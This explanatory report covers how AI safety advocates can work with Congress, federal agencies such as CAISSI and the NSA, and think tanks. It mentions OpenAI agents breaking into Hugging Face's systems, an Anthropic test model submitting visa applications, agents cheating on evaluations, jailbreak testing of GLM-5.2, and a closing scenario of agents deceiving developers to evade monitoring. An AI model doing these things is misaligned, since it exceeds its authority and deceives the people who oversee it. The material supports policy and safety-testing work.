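# Engaging think tanks and federal agencies on AI safety alongside Congress

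## What Congress, federal agencies and think tanks can each do

Congress, the executive branch and think tanks all shape US federal policy on AI. Congress passes laws and decides what the government spends. The executive branch, meaning the president, the White House offices and the departments and agencies below them, carries out the laws and makes a good deal of policy of its own. Think tanks research policy from outside government, advise both branches and try to get their findings used. AI safety engagement means bringing evidence, warnings or proposals about serious harm from advanced AI to people who make or shape policy, and it can go through any of these institutions.

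The harms in question range from AI agents breaking into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, to AI helping with biological and chemical weapons, to humans losing control of AI systems altogether. The most extreme is human extinction. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

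In May and June 2023, a staff member of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, went to Washington to talk about these risks. The staff member, who writes as Orpheus, had dozens of meetings with congressional staff and some with people at agencies and think tanks. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a write-up of the trip by Orpheus and hath, covers only the congressional meetings. It explains who works in a member's office, what they ask and what to bring, but not how conversations at agencies or think tanks differed. One write-up is weak evidence about the whole field, but hath, who interviewed Orpheus, thought public resources were scarce even on the congressional side.

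Somebody planning the same trip today would want to know three things that the account leaves open: how the work differs between channels, who in government knows much about AI, and how what people learn in one channel reaches the others. The trip includes a small example of the third. Orpheus was helping to answer a request for information (RFI), a published notice in which an agency asks the public for evidence or views without proposing a rule. This one came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which wanted views on AI accountability and called its notice a "request for comment". Orpheus took the draft answer round Congress for reactions. The draft proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI, and staff kept asking whether there was draft legislation to go with it. Their question was reasonable because NTIA could at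 most recommend such a regime, and Congress would have to create it.

The career guide *The US AI policy landscape* separates formal powers, legal authorities such as making a regulation or spending money, from informal ones such as coordinating, arguing and setting the agenda. Informal powers are not binding, but they can determine how others use formal ones.

### Congress

Only Congress can pass binding national laws, and an executive order cannot override them. Creating or abolishing an agency generally takes a law, as does placing a duty on AI companies that a later president could not simply drop.

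*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, that were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027 has to start again.

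Congress also controls funding. The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models had about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre, now called CAISSI, was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until the fall of 2026. One draft bill would have authorised $100 million for it, and supporters tried to get something closer to that sum into a separate bill in the House Science Committee. They were blocked because the House Appropriations Committee limits how much an introduced bill can allocate, and the limit was $20 million. Even then, the bill would only have given permission to spend the $20 million. The money itself comes through appropriations, a separate process with different staff.

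Congress also conducts oversight through hearings, letters, reporting requirements and subpoenas. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm named Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Hearings like these force an official or an executive to answer in public, though they don't change the law. Someone with good evidence can give members a question to ask.

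Congressional staff do different work depending on their office. Personal office staff work for one member and cover many subjects. When Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a long draft AI bill in June 2026, Trahan's office named the California laws the draft would override. Committee staff work on their committee's subject, which for the House Science Committee has lately included whether CAISI should stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or move elsewhere, perhaps to another department. Every bill has to get through a committee, which amends it and votes on whether to send it on. According to the guide, committee staff therefore often influence policy more directly than personal office staff, though offices vary a lot.

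The June draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages and covered so many subjects that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee with jurisdiction. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the bills sent to the Science Committee cleared it over the summer. By mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, the part about catastrophic risk, was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte, who co-led the original, was not formally on the new version.

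That pace is normal. Standalone bills rarely pass, so most policy changes are made through legislation Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation. A proposal with a keen sponsor and good text can still go nowhere until somebody finds a bill to attach it to.

### The White House and the agencies

The White House has around 2,000 staff and oversees an executive branch of about three million people. It sets priorities for the agencies, settles disputes among them and proposes the budget, which Congress then rewrites. Its quickest formal tool is the executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page describes as a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action.

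Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the most important order for frontier models. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

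Under the order's closing clauses, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and with money Congress has appropriated. The order also gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court, so a group that thinks an agency has ignored it cannot sue based on the order alone.

Orders are also easy to undo. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies immediately on returning to office. The next president could do the same to Order 14409. An order can also change something as trivial as the government's vocabulary in a day. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026),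 the official term for AI has been "super intelligence" since 29 September 2026.

Much of what the White House does about AI companies rests on no formal power. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. Officials met the signatories again in December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. This is faster than any of the bills in Congress would be, but the commitments last only as long as the companies and this White House want them to.

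The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump created in October. Its chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, is a political appointee, meaning that the administration chose him and he would normally leave with it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and that Trump said it would reach out to public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. In principle, this outreach is an opening for AI safety engagement, although Trump has also called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

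The executive branch has roughly 4,000 political appointees. Nearly everyone else is a career official, a civil servant who normally stays when administrations change. The closest example in AI is the testing staff at CAISI, which began its work under Biden and continued under Trump, although some of the staff may not hold career posts. The law requires career posts to be nonpartisan. Some analysts argue that the Trump administration has begun vetting candidates for these posts politically, which would make career officials less distinct from appointees.

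Federal agencies handle most of the government's practical dealings with AI. They have at least five roles, and a proposal that suits one role may be useless for another.

Federal agencies test AI models. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. The centre also commissions tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers one for judging the risks of AI in chemistry.

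Federal agencies fund about $200 billion of research and development a year. In 2024, the national AI research institutes received $69 million in federal money, while autonomous military applications received about $11 billion.

Federal agencies buy AI tools, and can refuse to. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and Trump and the defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of its tools across government. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted the oddity that Anthropic was meanwhile renegotiating a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. The government may not have a single position on an AI developer.

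Federal agencies write rules. For most binding rules, an agency must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and consider them before making the rule final, a process called notice and comment. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report regularly on their training runs and safety tests. It took comments for a month but had not made the rule final when Biden left office. A request for information (RFI) comes before a proposed rule and commits the agency to less, so answering one can shape what the agency proposes. By the time people comment on a proposed rule, the agency has already written the text.

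Federal agencies also enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and competition, has investigated companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products. It didn't need an AI law because the ordinary rules against deceiving customers already applied.

An agency can have the legal authority for a decision that other people effectively make. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Commerce had the legal authority to do so, and its own centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, which relied partly on unnamed sources and on Politico's reporting, the outcome came from a contest among people with influence over the president, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The centre's evaluations seem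 to have had little influence, and nobody in government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

The episode is also in tension with Order 14409, which deliberately authorises no licence. The administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the question in Washington is whether the government should approve models under a statute, with criteria and a named decision-maker, more than whether it should approve them at all.

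### Think tanks

Think tanks have no formal power. They cannot pass, fund, test or forbid anything, and they work through research, advice and people.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which the Federation of American Scientists published in October 2026, is an example of the advice think tanks can give. It identifies a design flaw in Order 14409. The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The memo proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The memo also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access, since the order contains none.

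This memo is a typical and fairly careful think tank product, though nobody at the Pentagon or NIST is required to read it. It accepts the administration's policy, identifies a gap and names the body that could fill it. Neither proposal includes a draft bill, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The memo also includes the caveat that an extra assessor would require time and resources.

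Think tanks also influence policy through their staff. New administrations fill many of their political posts from think tanks that share their outlook, and those recruits bring their ideas with them. Advocacy organisations overlap with think tanks but put more of their effort into lobbying, and some groups don't fit neatly into either category. The guide calls the effects of think tank work "lumpy", meaning occasionally large but mostly hard to predict. It quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, who thought most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if the test is getting policy implemented.

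## Which parts of the US government hold AI expertise

The federal officials who know the most about frontier models have little power over them. CAISI tests models before release but cannot delay or block one. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more say, but it works in secret and, under Order 14409, only on cyber capabilities. The people who decide what happens to a model, as in the dispute over Mythos, are mostly senior political appointees with backgrounds in law, finance and politics. Congress has its own advisers, but fewer than in the 1970s.

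Much of this arrangement is less than three months old. Several names and reporting lines changed in November alone, so anyone planning a meeting should check them first.

### CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's institute for measurement and technical standards. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible AI development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some frontier developers did not sign and that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

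Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute a new mandate when it became CAISI in June 2025. His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

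The change to CAISSI this autumn altered almost nothing except the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks nearly word for word, with "SI" for super intelligence where the 2025 statement had "AI". Neither version mentions humans losing control of AI systems, though the words "such as" before the listed dangers leave room for it. The centre's research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, so some staff evidently work on related problems. But a director who wanted to put much effort into loss of control would have to justify it under a mandate that names other dangers.

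The centre has had three leaders since April 2026. A former Anthropic researcher became director that month, but the White House asked for the researcher's resignation within days. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The next director, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He left after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express (2026). The acting director, Arvind Raman, is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who also heads the centre's parent institute.

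Testing expanded greatly during Fall's short tenure. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes the agreements as building on earlier partnerships. They cover evaluations before and after release and joint research, and they support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that the centre convenes. Other agencies can therefore learn what the centre finds about a model even when nothing is made public.

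Very little has appeared in public since. According to the Journal article, White House officials told the centre to take down the May announcement while they completed Order 14409. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, but internal testing continued.

Yet on 17 July the centre published a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was still the latest news item on the centre's page in late November. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) says that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. This would fit a policy of publishing reports on Chinese models but not American ones, though nobody in the administration has confirmed such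 a policy.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fair idea of what the centre's staff can do. It concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, when it came out in June. The model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The centre compares models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about ten times out of eleven.

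The evaluators also tried to hijack the model while it was working as an agent, and to jailbreak it, which means using prompts designed to get round its safeguards. NIST (2026) says GLM-5.2 may resist such attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models the centre has tested. This resistance offers limited protection, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards anyway.

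In October the White House seemed ready to take more direct control of the centre. On the 12th the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce, according to CNA's account of the report. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would be around the time the White House forced out the first of this year's directors.

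It is still unclear whether the three officials moved, but two former officials told the Associated Press in early November that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. Cairncross, one of the two intended supervisors, has since lost his job. On this evidence, the centre still formally belongs to NIST and Commerce, but the White House directs at least some of its work.

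Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both views have merit. The centre's tests seem to have counted for little in the dispute over Mythos, so better access to the people who make such decisions could be useful. But Congress and outside researchers, who used to be able to read the centre's findings, can't use them if they stay in the White House.

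The Associated Press reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's figure was about $15 million, though the two figures may cover different funding. Either budget is very small for an organisation that tests the products of several of the world's richest companies. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", but neither its report nor NIST's page for the centre gives a headcount.

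Testing methods are a further problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check, for example, whether an agent booked the right flight, but miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. A larger budget would help, but part of the difficulty is scientific.

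Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the administration also encourages the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators, a question the mandate leaves open.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Order 14409 gives the main roles in assessing frontier models to the security agencies and the Treasury. The text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISSI. The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, must build the scheme. They must consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, and several White House officials. According to the Journal article, some in the administration complained that this gave a new group work CAISSI was already doing.

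The order sets out the following steps.

1. The three bodies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They use it to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
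3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Commerce is not on this second list.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
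5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. They are also a maximum, so under the order's wording a developer could take part and give the government only a week. Earlier drafts reportedly had 90 days, and a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes the cut as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation. It also suggests that taking part may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that declines risks extra scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

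For AI safety, the main limit is that the benchmark in step 1 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was only average at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's mandate does include biological and chemical risks, so the two systems overlap less than the officials' complaint implies.

The order's other tasks are mostly about defence. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian government systems. It was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The attorney general is to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing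 criminal laws.

The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary scheme could fall short if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It added that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. The service also noted a shift from AI safety (aligning AI with human values) to AI security (protection from threats such as cyberattacks).

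The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official gave no details of its contents. Outsiders therefore had only the order's text to guide them, and it does not specify where the threshold lies or how much of the 30 days developers should offer.

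### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has a great deal of political weight, but its leaders have little technical expertise. Its leader, Jay Clayton, has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

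According to the profiles in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton studied engineering before law and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Ferguson was a Senate lawyer and then Virginia's solicitor general. Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They have experience in regulation, government and the technology business, but the profiles mention no AI research.

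The Super Intelligence Force's wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice as external participants (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Congress did not create it, and it cannot fine a company or order one to stop. But its leaders can use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson runs the Federal Trade Commission, and Clayton told CNBC that enforcement against AI wrongdoing would go through that agency or the Justice Department.

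At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and set up three committees. CNA lists them as reporting and response under Michael, critical infrastructure under Kupor, and law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson. Michael's job includes designing a way for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A separate working group, under Clayton and Cairncross, was to oversee the accord that AI companies signed in September.

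*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules, so for now the force has no rule of its own against late reporting.

The charter gives the force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to send the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. The reported charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. A recommendation for such a duty would be the most concrete opening for Congress from this process. The force may disband after it reports,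 because the White House described it as established for 120 days in its account of the meeting. Stephen Miller has since replaced Wiles as White House chief of staff, so he will presumably receive the report alongside Trump.

Clayton also said Sacks would lead a risk study. This appears to be the report the force agreed to commission from the president's science advisers, a council that includes Sacks. According to Stan, the report will look at cybersecurity, including the protection of critical infrastructure, at biosecurity and other uses of AI that can help or harm, and at "model control and accountability". The last of these subjects is the closest to loss of control. Sacks has warned that overzealous model testing could slow deployment and hold back innovation, so people who favour strong testing have reason to send their evidence early.

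The force has also set dates for the companies. Each signatory will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord, in addition to the auditors and internal standards described above, Reuters reported. The force will know whether the companies have met their first deadlines by the time its own report is due. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity.

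### The White House science and cyber offices

The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across agencies. Its director, Kratsios, was the federal government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. The NSA director must consult him before deciding whether a model is covered, and CAISSI lists the office as an agency to work with. The office may therefore have more influence over testing than its formal role suggests.

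Kratsios and Sacks were also the original co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can have up to 24 members from academia, industry and government, according to MeriTalk. The council only gives advice. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found this year's members more narrowly focused on technology development than earlier ones. The Biden White House had advertised its members' expertise as ranging from astrophysics to social science. The narrower focus matters for the risk study because biosecurity and model control need different specialists from those who build AI products.

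The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Cairncross, a longtime Republican National Committee official, ran it until November and helped lead the response to Anthropic's Mythos. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is taking over. Davies was previously a senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported firing Cairncross for lacking the credentials for the job.

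Replacing Cairncross probably adds technical knowledge, but it also removes the official who carried out Order 14409, was to help oversee the companies' accord and was in line to supervise the CAISSI officials. Groups that spent the year getting to know him now have to start again.

### Security, defence and enforcement agencies

Many other agencies hold some expertise, usually about one use or one danger of AI.

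| Body | What it knows | What it may decide | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | How good AI models are at hacking, from classified tests | Which models are covered frontier models | Defense secretary |
| CISA | Cyber defence of civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | Binding security directives for civilian agencies | Homeland security secretary |
| Treasury Department | Software vulnerabilities, through the clearinghouse | How to coordinate fixes with companies that volunteer | President |
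| Bureau of Industry and Security | Trade in advanced chips and other sensitive technology | Export controls, which bind companies | Commerce secretary |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear science, supercomputing and classified research | No general power over AI companies | Energy secretary |
| Pentagon Super Intelligence Office | Military uses of AI and data | How to run its own programmes | Defense secretary |
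| Justice Department task force | Crime and fraud involving AI | Enforcement priorities to recommend | Attorney general |
| Agency chief AI officers | Their own agency's use of AI | Matters internal to the agency | Head of the agency |

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic's models in June. These controls are the only power in the table that has so far kept a frontier model off the market. The bureau and CAISI are both part of Commerce, and Lutnick said in a 2025 statement that they would work together regularly. Commerce therefore has staff who can evaluate a model and the legal means to restrict it.

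CISA is closer to the organisations that AI-enabled attacks would hit. It has a say in designating covered models and designing the voluntary framework, but in November it still had no Senate-confirmed director. Senators questioned the nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff.

NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days after Order 14409, tells the energy secretary to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, alongside the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center. The order itself does not mention the Energy Department. The department is also one of CAISSI's partners in developing evaluation methods. Its laboratories are a sensible place to look for people who understand nuclear risks and can work with classified material, though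 their part in frontier AI policy is much less clear from the public record than the NSA's.

The Pentagon's main AI office uses AI but does not regulate the companies that supply it. Founded in December 2021 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, it became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 to match the terminology in Executive Order 14434. It supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that existing programmes and solicitations continue as before. Its staff know a lot about what happens when a large organisation relies on AI.

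The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact for Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also advise on legislative and regulatory proposals through the department's policy and legislative offices. Its instructions are to favour proposals that support innovation "without burdensome regulation", which suggests it would be unlikely to favour a licensing bill.

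Chief AI officers mainly oversee how their agencies use AI and are not necessarily policy experts. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of the roughly two dozen who sat on a White House-led council in 2025. Most had other jobs. Five were also their agency's chief information officer, five had data leadership roles and three were chief technology officers. They can explain what their agency buys and why, but a proposal about frontier developers would usually be outside their remit.

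### Congress's own advisers

Congress has its own research agencies, which work for members of both parties and do not make policy. Their staff explain subjects, check what federal agencies have done, or estimate what proposals would cost.

The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes short explainers and answers questions from congressional offices. Its paper on Order 14409 came out on 9 July 2026, five weeks after Trump signed the order. The paper listed nine tasks with the agencies responsible and almost all the due dates, described what the order left open, and set out options for Congress without recommending any. It is well suited to a staffer with an hour to prepare for a hearing. But the service works mainly from documents and does not test models, so when a benchmark is classified or an evaluation is unpublished, it can identify what information is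 missing but cannot supply it.

The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and reports to Congress. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The team covers all of science and technology, so it spends only part of its time on AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment.

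Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain complex technologies to lawmakers. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Some were quick responses, while deeper analyses cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress closed it in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

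The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who with Kosar argued in 2018 for bringing it back, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Even $45 million is at least three times what CAISSI gets. Graves also thinks a new office would have to work differently, because committees are less central to Congress than they were in the 1990s.

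In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that in-house expertise at the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Committees also had about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. These figures cover all subjects, not AI specifically, and the Government Accountability Office's technology team has grown. But the overall decline helps explain why so few people in Congress have time to learn a difficult new field.

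Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, also pointed to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which reduced the deference courts give to agencies' readings of the law. Congress now has more reason to write technical detail into statutes, even though it has fewer specialists to do that work.

The shortage is obvious to people who advise Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff come with little direction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI". He thinks technical talent is especially short on the right. Company briefings, think tanks and fellowships fill part of the gap. Congress could fill more of it by spending a trivial share of the federal budget on its own experts. Kosar says it doesn't because voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

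## Deciding which body to approach

The officials who understand a problem best often can't grant what an outsider wants, so anyone with a request should work out who can grant it before arranging meetings. Five questions help, roughly in this order.

1. Does anyone already have the legal power to do it? If an agency does, start there. If nobody does, only Congress can create the power.
2. How soon is it needed? An agency can sometimes change its own work within weeks, while a bill can take years.
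3. How easily could someone undo it? A new director can drop a project and a new president can revoke an order, but repealing a law takes another law.
4. Is the proposal developed enough to hand over? An agency needs something it can run, and congressional staff need text or something close to it. A vague idea usually needs a think tank first.
5. Who would oppose it, and could they stop it?

It can be hard to establish what an agency has the legal power to do, because administrations sometimes claim powers that others dispute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state AI laws that conflict with it, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President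 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Anyone whose request depends on a disputed power should get legal advice first, since a court could later overturn whatever the agency grants.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, shows why durability matters. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department's rule on regular reporting was still a proposal, so no duty to report survived. The government's testing centre survived under new names and with a new mandate. A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order, because an agency normally has to repeat notice and comment to repeal one.

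### Asking CAISSI for a new test

Suppose a researcher finds that some AI agents deceive their developers to get round controls or monitoring, and wants CAISSI to test for this. An agency is the obvious place to start because the centre already tests models. It wouldn't need a new law or a public comment period to add a test, and it could in principle use one on the next model it receives.

The researcher should bring tasks that elicit the behaviour, a way of scoring them and results from publicly available models. CAISI could then run the test on unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards reduced, which few outside researchers can do. The researcher could also borrow a definition from state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* indicates that the frontier AI laws in California and New York cover models that use deception to evade their developers' controls or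 monitoring.

This might not work. CAISI's mandate names cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its director might consider deception a distraction. The researcher could answer that an agent which hides a break-in from its developer is a cybersecurity problem, but that argument wouldn't cover every kind of deception. The White House directs at least some of the centre's work, so the director's agreement might not be enough.

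CAISI could quickly drop the test, because its leaders have changed often this year and the next one could have other priorities. Even if the test stayed in use, it might achieve little, because the centre can't delay a model's release and hasn't been publishing its findings on American models. If the researcher wants to keep models that fail the test off the market, a new test alone won't be enough.

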